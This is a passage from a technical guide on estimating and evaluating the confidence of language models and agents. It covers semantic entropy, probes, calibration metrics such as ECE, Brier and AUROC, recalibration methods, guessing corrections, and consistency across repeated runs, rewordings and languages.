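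The original form of semantic entropy weights each group by the model's token probabilities. Counting answers, as in the example, works about as well and needs only text. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, with these average AUROCs:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wording | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

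The grouping can go wrong. A model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when BSkyB launched its digital service. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and grouping them requires up to 90 comparisons. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) avoids the comparisons by computing uncertainty from the token probabilities of the sampled answers, though it still needs several samples.

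Long texts take even more computation, because one biography can contain both true and false claims. Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers per question. Even with one question per claim, a text with 20 claims needs 60 extra answers.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't detect a wrong answer that a model gives consistently. If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten answers of "Canberra". This is because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not whether the answers in them are correct.

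Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They designed the method for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which they call confabulations. (Confusingly, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses that word for errors that survive every rewording.)

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, affects how many errors look consistent. At a temperature near 0, a model picks the most likely token almost every time, so its repeated answers agree even when it is guessing. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both found more confident hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Some remained at 1, so raising the temperature only partly helps.

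Rewording the question between samples can expose errors that depend on the original wording. Wang and Zhang tested one such method, SPUQ, with the original question and four rewordings. On GPT-5-mini, its AUROC averaged 0.77, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy. Across all four models, the advantage was smaller (0.78 compared with 0.76). Detecting errors that persist across the rewordings requires a different kind of evidence.

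### Probes on internal activations

A model that repeats a misconception may still process it differently from a fact. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such differences in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Training a probe requires access to the activations and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. After that, scoring an answer takes almost no extra computation.

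In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, which supplies correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. On held-out questions, the probes had AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.97, far better than semantic entropy or P(True). On ordinary questions, the probes did only as well as those methods.

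A very simple probe can average the activations for correct and incorrect answers separately, then score a new answer by which average it is closer to. Cho and colleagues found that this worked about as well as a trained classifier once they had reduced the activations to the few dimensions that best separated correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-2, an old and small model, 25 labelled answers gave an AUROC of 0.69, and 100 gave 0.76.

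Cho and colleagues tested the probes only on answers they had supplied themselves, and left answers written by the model to future work. Probes also transfer badly between datasets. Those trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

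These results seem to conflict with the table above, where a classifier trained on activations did worse than semantic entropy. The difference is probably due to the questions, since TruthfulQA concentrates on misconceptions, which models tend to repeat, while Farquhar and colleagues used general questions, where arbitrary errors seem to be common. A builder could sample several answers to each of some questions the model is known to get wrong, and consider a probe if most of the errors are consistent across samples.

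### Other models as a check

Another way to catch a repeated error is to compare the answer with one from a different model that may not make the same error. For classifiers, a builder can train several copies from different random starting points and use the disagreement between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Training and running five copies takes about five times as much compute as one.

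Few developers can afford to train five large language models, but they can compare existing ones. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues, who checked one model's answers against another's and found that even a weaker second model added useful information. The comparison helps more when the models make different errors, because two models that learned the same misconception from the same web pages will agree on it.

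The second model can also learn to predict the first one's errors. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) gave an early example in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. Their first model was a version of BERT, an early language model, which they trained on the SQuAD dataset to find answers in Wikipedia passages. The second was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities.

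Kamath and colleagues trained the second model on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another dataset. They then tested the pair on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset that neither model had seen. The coverage figures below are for a selective risk of 20%:

| Confidence score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| BERT's highest probability | 48% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 54% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56% |
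| Average of 30 runs of BERT, with parts randomly switched off | 57% |
| A perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 75% |

The second model is fast, but it needs labelled examples of the first model's successes and failures. The 30 runs need no labels, but they take 30 times as long and require access to the model's internals. Both methods are far from a perfect ranking.

### Scores on the input

A system can also check whether an input looks like its training data, regardless of the answer. A low maximum class probability is one warning sign, but class probabilities don't reflect the overall level of the raw scores. Raw scores of 10, 2 and 1 for one input give the same probabilities as 5, −3 and −4 for another, with more than 99.9% on the first class. The energy score, −log Σ exp(raw score), is about −10 for the first input and −5 for the second. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so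 the second one looks less familiar.

Distance scores measure how far a model's activations on an input are from its activations on training examples. An input far from all of the examples is unfamiliar. Computing these scores requires access to the activations and to representative training data, which customers of a commercial language model rarely have.

Models can get unfamiliar inputs right. The stream classifier is always wrong about a 55th kind of insect, but a question-answering model may well find the answer in an unfamiliar kind of passage. In the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, the coverage possible with a perfect ranking implies that BERT answered about 60% of the mixture correctly. Half of the mixture was unfamiliar, so even if BERT answered every SQuAD question correctly, it must have been right on at least a fifth of the unfamiliar ones. A system that rejected every unfamiliar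 question would lose those correct answers and keep every error on familiar questions.

### How familiarity can produce an invented answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests how familiarity can cause a language model to make a confident error. It describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku that looked for "features", patterns of activation inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group, the "can't answer" features, is on by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information.

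When a question is about a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features that represent a known person or answer become active and suppress the default of declining, so the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" is unknown, so the default remains on and the model declines. The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question. The model then answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

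The same thing can happen without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person, recognising the name may be enough to suppress the default, and the model then produces a plausible answer without the facts to support it. For example, when the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude refused to answer.

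Refusal training seems to matter here. Ivgi and colleagues gave models that lacked this training a prompt that began a list of 25 manga by an invented artist. In the Pythia family, the share of invented answers on such prompts rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of the models abstained.

The Claude experiments tested one model on a few short prompts. Anthropic reports that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and takes a few hours of human work for a prompt of tens of words. The method is therefore not yet a practical source of confidence scores. The experiments also suggest that a score could mislead if it measured only how well a model recognises the subject, since Claude recognised Karpathy's name.

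### Choosing a source

For a closed model that returns only text, Wang and Zhang's comparison is a good guide. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three sets of questions.

| Score | Answers generated per question | All four models | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of doubt, converted to a number | 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| One stated number | 1 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Probabilities for several candidates | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
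| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Probabilities for several candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

It makes sense to try the candidate list first, because it did about as well with one response as semantic entropy did with six. Averaging over five samples clearly improved the results for three of the four models, but not for GPT-5-mini. That exception may be noise. It came from CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, where GPT-5-mini was right about 94% of the time, so the score had only about 28 errors in 500 answers to detect.

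Wang and Zhang also got good results from methods that combine stated confidence with agreement. One of them, DiNCo, checks whether the model is equally confident in answers that can't all be true. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to Boeing, 0.8 to Airbus and 0.7 to Embraer when it rates each separately. DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 2.4, which gives 0.38. If 70% of repeated answers are also Boeing, the final score is the average of 0.38 and 0.7, or 0.54.

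With an open model, token probabilities are available and take little compute to use, so it makes sense to try them first. In the multimodal comparison, the best method for 11 of the 12 models was a refinement of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of strict groups. Scoring each answer by its most uncertain token gave an AUROC only 0.04 to 0.09 lower, and P(True) did almost as well as the best method in the largest models. A probe is worth adding if the system makes consistent errors and the builder has labelled answers to the kind of questions the system will get.

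These comparisons scored answers to questions, not agents, which take a series of actions such as searching, running code and sending messages. Some of the sources are harder to use with agents. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of being right and any error ruins the task, the task has a 36% chance of success, so high confidence at every step can be misleading. Repeating the whole task ten times is expensive, and the agent could send the same message each time.

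It makes sense to sample several proposals for an agent's next action before carrying out any of them, at least when the action would be hard to undo. If the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, the system can count matching proposals without using a model to compare their meanings. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) calls this version discrete semantic entropy and uses it for questions with fixed options.

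Agreement among proposals won't reveal a mistake made earlier in the task. If an agent writes down the wrong customer's name at step 3, all ten proposals at step 10 may use that name. A second model has a better chance of noticing the mistake if it checks the action against the original request instead of the agent's notes.

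## Checking confidence scores against results

Checking confidence scores requires a set of answers marked right or wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, but only 45 of those (75%) are correct, so it is overconfident about them. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those (60%) are correct, which matches their score.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

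To make a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the points for low-confidence answers are on the diagonal, and those for high-confidence answers are 15 percentage points below it.

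Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram doesn't show how many answers are in each bin. A large gap might come from only three answers, so it helps to print the counts or add a histogram.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin b holds n_b of the n answers, with accuracy a_b and average confidence c_b, then:

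ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |a_b − c_b|

In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, so confidence differs from accuracy by 9 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so it is worth reporting average confidence minus accuracy as well. Here that is 0.78 − 0.69 = +0.09, and the plus sign means overconfidence.

ECE also ignores discrimination, so it would be zero if the system gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.69.

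### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The example's total is 22.2, so its Brier score is 0.222.

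Suppose a group of answers has confidence p, and a share q of them is correct. The group's average Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on the confidence, and it is smallest when p = q, so a system gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". ECE doesn't favor the true probabilities in this way, because the uninformative 0.69 gets a perfect result.

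Averaging over groups gives a split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Let w be each group's share of the answers, and let a be the overall accuracy:

Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures miscalibration. Its name in the literature, "reliability", is confusing because a larger value is worse. The second term, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between groups, so better discrimination improves the Brier score. The third depends only on accuracy and equals the Brier score of a system that gives every answer a confidence of *a*.

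In the example, miscalibration is 0.0135, resolution is 0.0054 and uncertainty is 0.2139. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have more resolution than miscalibration, and these scores have less. Giving every answer 0.69 removes both miscalibration and resolution, and improves the Brier score to 0.214. Changing 0.9 to 0.75 and leaving 0.6 alone is better, because it removes the miscalibration but keeps the resolution, which lowers the Brier score to 0.2085.

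The same problem occurs with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, small open models were right about 28% of the time.

| Confidence score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
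| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) because it stayed close to the overall accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never exceeded 0.5 after correction. A system that answered only when this confidence was above 0.5 would have refused every question in those nine combinations.

A Brier score can also mislead when it isn't split into its parts, because it combines accuracy with the quality of the confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the score to rank 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The paper calls Opus the best calibrated, although the model's stated confidence was too low on all four types of question.

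A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as Gemini's, despite getting only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to overall accuracy, would have produced a score of about 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer's actual confidence scores improved on that baseline by about 0.10, and Gemini's by only 0.04. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows how much of a good Brier score can come from accuracy alone.

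The log score is the average of −ln(p) for correct answers and −ln(1 − p) for wrong ones. It is also proper, and Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score can be split in a similar way. The example scores 0.662. It would score 0.619 if every answer got 0.69, and 0.607 after the correction to 0.75.

The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how severely it penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong answer. Raising that confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to almost 1, but triples the log penalty, from 2.3 to 6.9. A single wrong answer at 100% makes the log score infinite. Language models often output a confidence of 100%, so a tester who uses the log score has to cap confidence below that, and the result may depend heavily on the cap.

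### AUROC and the risk–coverage curve

AUROC measures discrimination by comparing every correct answer with every wrong one. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 such pairs. In 45 × 16 = 720 of them, the correct answer has the higher confidence. In another 1,059, the two are tied, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore (720 + 529.5)/2,139, or about 0.58. If every answer gets a confidence of 0.69, every pair is tied and AUROC is 0.5.

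AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect miscalibration. It also doesn't measure how often the system is right. A model that is often wrong can have a higher AUROC than one that is rarely wrong, if the first model's scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The risk–coverage curve, which takes accuracy into account, plots selective risk against coverage as the answer threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest. In the example, the curve has only two points. If the system answers only the 60 confident cases, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 25%. If it answers everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 31%. No threshold can separate answers with the same confidence, so they have to be added to the curve together. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one program added them one at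 a time, which made the result depend on their random order.

The area under the curve is selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. If risk stays at 25% down to zero coverage and a straight line joins the two points, the example's area is 0.262. It would be 0.31 if the confidence scores did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at all, and about 0.054 if every correct answer ranked above every wrong one.

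Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking. An error in first place makes selective risk 100% at the first step and counts at every later step. Among 100 answers with different scores, it adds about seven times as much to the area as an error in 50th place.

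The alternative divides the errors by all questions, including those the system declined. An error in first place then adds only about twice as much to the area under the curve as one in 50th place. Using this area changed the ranking of confidence methods on five of the six datasets tested. A builder who has already chosen a threshold doesn't need either area and can instead read the curve at the coverage the threshold gives.

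### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Miscalibration is often easy to fix. The developer uses labelled examples that the model didn't train on to fit a simple correction to the confidence scores, then tests the corrected scores on another set of examples.

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by one positive number, T, before converting them into probabilities. (The same operation controls randomness when a language model picks tokens.) For example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 94%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 74%. Dividing by T doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the answer stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the best log score on the held-out examples.

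Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters raised the original error to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out examples.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces a raw score z with 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)). If the system reports only a probability p, the builder can use z = ln(p/(1 − p)). In the 100-answer example, a ≈ 0.39 and b ≈ 0.25 change 0.9 to 0.75 and leave 0.6 unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that, with two possible outcomes, temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling in which b is 0. The best temperature for the example is about 1.9, which changes 0.9 to 0.76 and 0.6 to 0.55. This nearly corrects the higher score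 but makes the lower one slightly underconfident. These results overstate how well both methods work, because the example uses the same 100 answers for fitting and testing.

Neither repair changes the example's AUROC or risk–coverage curve, because each applies the same increasing function to every score, which keeps the answers in the same order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an extreme case in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the results would advise even women at very high risk against advanced surgery.

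Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, because the new probability of the top class also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose one image has probabilities of 55%, 22.5% and 22.5%, and another has 54%, 46% and almost 0%. With T = 2, the top probabilities become 44% and 52%, so the second image now has the higher confidence. A builder who uses temperature scaling should therefore recompute AUROC.

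### Bins and small samples

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 answers at 0.81, of which 90% are correct, and 50 at 0.89, of which 80% are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated even though every score is wrong by 9 points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, given unlimited data, binning never overstates calibration error. For one image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

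A result that changes when the bins change may be unreliable. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found relative differences in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly gave confidence scores such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many answers into a different bin. Giving each value its own bin makes sense when there are so few distinct values. For continuous scores, bins with equal numbers of answers are usually better than bins of equal width.

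Using more bins also inflates ECE when there are few answers. Even a perfectly calibrated system's accuracy will differ a little from its stated confidence in each bin by chance, and ECE counts every such gap as an error. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 200 answers with confidence close to 80%, split into ten bins of 20, its ECE will average about 7 percentage points. With 2,000 answers in ten bins, it will average a little over 2. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* when they simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier. They suggest putting the same number of answers in each bin and using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Choosing by this measure gave the best correction to the confidence scores for seven of ten real classifiers, compared with three for ordinary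 ECE.

A tester can check for this effect by keeping the real confidence scores and simulating the outcomes, so that an answer scored at 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right. Averaging the ECE over many simulations gives the amount expected from chance alone. For the 100-answer example, this average is about 0.04, compared with the observed 0.09.

The 100 answers are enough to establish overconfidence but not discrimination. If the 60 confident answers each had a 90% chance of being right, 45 or fewer would be correct less than once in a thousand tests. Accuracy differs by 15 points between the confident and doubtful answers, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −4 to +34 points. To get an interval for a measure without a simple formula, such as AUROC, testers can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws the same number of answers with replacement and recomputes the measure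 each time. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 redraws of 894 patients.

### Averages that hide a group

A system can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated on particular topics. Suppose that 20 of the 40 doubtful answers in the example are about aircraft, with 16 correct, and 20 are about medicines, with 8 correct. All 40 have a score of 0.6, so the system is underconfident about aircraft and overconfident about medicines. The overall diagram doesn't show this, because 24 of the 40 answers are correct, which matches the score. Temperature scaling can't fix it, since it adjusts all scores of 0.6 in the same way.

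Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for this pattern in 12 language models on four benchmarks. They found it in many combinations of model and benchmark, but in others the confidence scores were off in much the same way across the questions. Questions can also be divided by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested two multilingual models and found much worse calibration in other languages than in English, regardless of how many bins were used to measure it.

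The simplest check is to draw a separate reliability diagram for each group that matters to users, such as each language, subject or type of customer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires a system to be calibrated within every listed group, even when groups overlap, as medical questions and questions in Spanish can.

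Because nobody can list every group of questions in advance, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a model to place questions with similar calibration errors near each other, then average the errors in each neighbourhood. In a simulation with three hidden groups, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. In real tests the true errors are unknown, and estimates for small groups are noisy, so a group that appears miscalibrated needs to be tested on new questions before anyone adjusts its scores.

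### Wrong answer keys and long answers

Errors in the answer key make a well-calibrated system look overconfident. If the key is wrong for 5% of questions, a system that states 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time will appear to be right only about 94% of the time. The sign of this problem is a cluster of very confident answers that were marked wrong but turn out to be correct. If 3 of the 15 confident errors in the example were marking mistakes, ECE would fall from 0.09 to 0.06.

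Automatic marking causes the same problem. In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, people checked 200 automatically marked answers and disagreed with five of the marks. All five were correct mathematical answers that the program had rejected because of their formatting. Testers should first check the answers that were marked wrong despite the highest confidence, since those affect the result most. They should also check a random sample of all answers, including those marked correct. Otherwise they will find only the marking mistakes that count against the system, and the corrected result will be too favourable.

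Long answers are hard to mark because they can be partly correct. A biography with 19 true claims and one false one is wrong under a strict rule, but 95% right if the tester marks each claim. If calibration changes a lot with the marking rule, the confidence score probably doesn't refer to anything definite. It is better to split the answer into claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did for semantic entropy, and give each claim its own confidence score and mark. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compares confidence with correctness for every token in machine translation.

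Claims from the same answer are often wrong together. If a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of its claims may be false. Fifty biographies with 20 claims each therefore provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate questions, and a bootstrap should resample whole biographies rather than individual claims. Trivial claims can also raise accuracy without helping a user, so the tester needs a rule for excluding them.

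### What to report

Van Calster and colleagues recommend four things for medical models: AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for each outcome, and a measure of whether the model improves decisions. For a system that can abstain, a minimum report would contain:

- the number of questions, the accuracy, the exact prompt, and how the tester counted refusals
- a reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin, for all questions and for each important group
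- the Brier score, with its miscalibration and resolution terms
- AUROC
- the risk–coverage curve, with the intended threshold marked on it
- the average score under the penalty that users actually face
- an interval for each figure

Confidence scores depend on how the prompt asks for them. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats, the results hardly correlated. A model can also look better calibrated by declining hard questions, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

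No single figure can replace the list. The table compares the three sets of scores for the same 100 answers. Its last two columns apply the answer rule, with 1 point for a correct answer. One column deducts 2 points for an error, which gives a threshold of 0.67, and the other deducts 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8.

| Confidence scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Points, penalty 2 | Points, penalty 4 |
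|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 | 15 | −15 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 | 15 | 0 |

ECE doesn't distinguish a constant score of 0.69 from the corrected scores, though the constant earns 8 fewer points at a penalty of 2. AUROC doesn't distinguish the original scores from the corrected ones, though the original scores lose 15 points at a penalty of 4. Even the Brier score ranks the constant above the original scores, though the original scores are better for a user whose penalty is 2.

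## Testing whether correct answers are luck

All the measures in that comparison count a lucky answer as correct. Detecting luck takes further tests, and the right test depends on the source of the luck. The system may have guessed. It may behave differently from one attempt to the next, and the tester happened to see a good attempt. Or it may consistently rely on something that only happened to point to the right answer.

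### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model scores 70% on questions with four options. If it knows some of the answers and picks at random for the rest, its accuracy is:

a = k + (1 − k)/m

Here a is the accuracy, k is the share of questions the model can answer correctly without guessing, and m is the number of options. Solving for k gives (ma − 1)/(m − 1), which is (2.8 − 1)/3 = 0.6. The model therefore guesses on the other 40% of questions. A quarter of those guesses are right, so lucky guesses account for 10% of all questions and one in seven of the correct answers.

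Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer gives the same result, since 70 − 30/3 = 60. Under the answer rule, that penalty sets a threshold of 25%, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

Correcting for guessing matters most when scores are low. University College London tested 33 models on climate questions in a study for UNESCO. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, the models were right about the combined effect of two climate policies 33.8% of the time. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian account of the same study, describes these results as no better than guessing. The models were right about single policies 72% to 89% of the time. If the only choices were more warming or less, those scores correspond to knowing 44% to 78% of the answers.

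The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is often false. A model that knows 40% of the answers and can narrow the other 60% down to two options will score 70%, but three in seven of its correct answers will be luck. Misconceptions have the opposite effect. A model that knows 65%, guesses at random on 20% and is wrongly convinced about 15% will also score 70%, but only one in fourteen of its correct answers will be luck.

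Chance accuracy can be higher than one divided by the number of options. The general correction is (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the measured accuracy and e is the best accuracy possible without looking at the input. If 2% of patients have a disease, a system that never reports it is 98% accurate, so e is 0.98 and an accuracy of 99% is corrected to 0.5.

None of this shows which individual answers were guesses. To find them, the tester can shuffle the options and ask again. A random guess among four options has a 1 in 16 chance of being right both times, so the model that knows 60% of the answers would get about 62.5% of the questions right twice, with only 2.5 points due to luck. Shuffling also exposes a preference for one letter, such as GPT-4.1's avoidance of option D, but not a habit of always picking the longest option. Removing the options will expose that habit, but it also makes the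 question harder, because a model may recognise an answer that it can't produce.

### Repeating the same task

An agent can rarely book a flight or fix a program by guessing blindly, but its behaviour can still vary between attempts. Two agents might each solve 80% of tasks on average, but one always solves the same 80% while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task. Running a benchmark five times can reveal this difference, which a single run can't show.

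| | Always solves the same 80% of tasks | Solves every task with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The 33% is 0.8 to the fifth power. Researchers call the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts pass@5, and the share solved in all five pass^5. A developer who publishes only pass@5 makes the erratic agent look almost perfect.

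The operator can learn which tasks the consistent agent fails and give those to people, but can't do this for the erratic agent, because it fails different tasks from one run to the next.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The formula compares the variance of the results, p(1 − p), with its largest possible value, 0.25. It gives 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when half of them succeed. An agent that approves a customer's refund in three out of five runs under the same policy gets 0.04 on that task.

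Five runs per task make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is, because it will succeed all five times on some tasks by chance and score 1 on them. On average, an estimate from K runs exceeds the true consistency C by (1 − C)/K, so the erratic agent in the table would get 0.36 + 0.64/5 = 0.488. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should get 0, but would average 0.2. The tester can remove this bias by replacing the average estimate Ĉ with (KĈ − 1)/(K − 1), which turns 0.488 back into 0.36.

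Five successes in a row on a single task are weak evidence of reliability, because the erratic agent also succeeds five times in a row a third of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of success is above 90% takes 29 successes in a row. Running that many trials is only worthwhile for a few tasks where a failure would do serious harm.

Consistency also has to appear next to accuracy, since an agent that fails every task every time has a perfect score.

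### Chatbots on different days

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested chatbots that the public uses. Fact-checkers and data scientists asked them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

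One question was when England last won a major football tournament. On some days several models correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they answered 2022. Anyone who tested them only on a day when they were right would have missed the error. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the models sounded equally confident whether their answers were right or out of date, so users couldn't tell which answers were correct.

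The results were mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases.

Daily repeats also mix several causes. An answer may change because of randomness in choosing tokens, because the company updated its product, or because a web search found different pages. Asking several times on the same day would separate the randomness from the other causes. Facts can change too, though that doesn't explain the football answers. Changing facts are more relevant to DeepSeek's answer on 15 September that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, about two months after Andy Burnham took over. Repeating the question that day might well have produced the same outdated answer.

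### Rewording, translating and objecting

An agent can give a stable answer to one wording of a request and fail on another. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" mean the same thing, so an agent that handles only the first was lucky that the tester chose that wording. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, with the ratio capped at 1.

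A ratio of averages can hide a lot of change. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, but after a rewording it fails 10 of those and solves 10 that it failed before. The ratio is 1, even though 20 outcomes changed. A tester can catch this by counting the changed outcomes and comparing that count with the number that change when the same wording is run twice. For the erratic agent in the table, two identical runs would disagree on 32% of tasks, and a tester without that baseline might attribute this variation to the rewording.

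The same problem appears in real data when questions are translated. The climate study used English and 12 other languages. IBTimes UK reports average accuracy of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. These averages are within about 10 points of each other, but the same model answered nearly half of the questions differently depending on the language, according to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате*. Many of the correct English answers therefore depended on the question being in English. A typical translation doesn't necessarily change half the answers, because with 13 languages there are many chances for one to differ.

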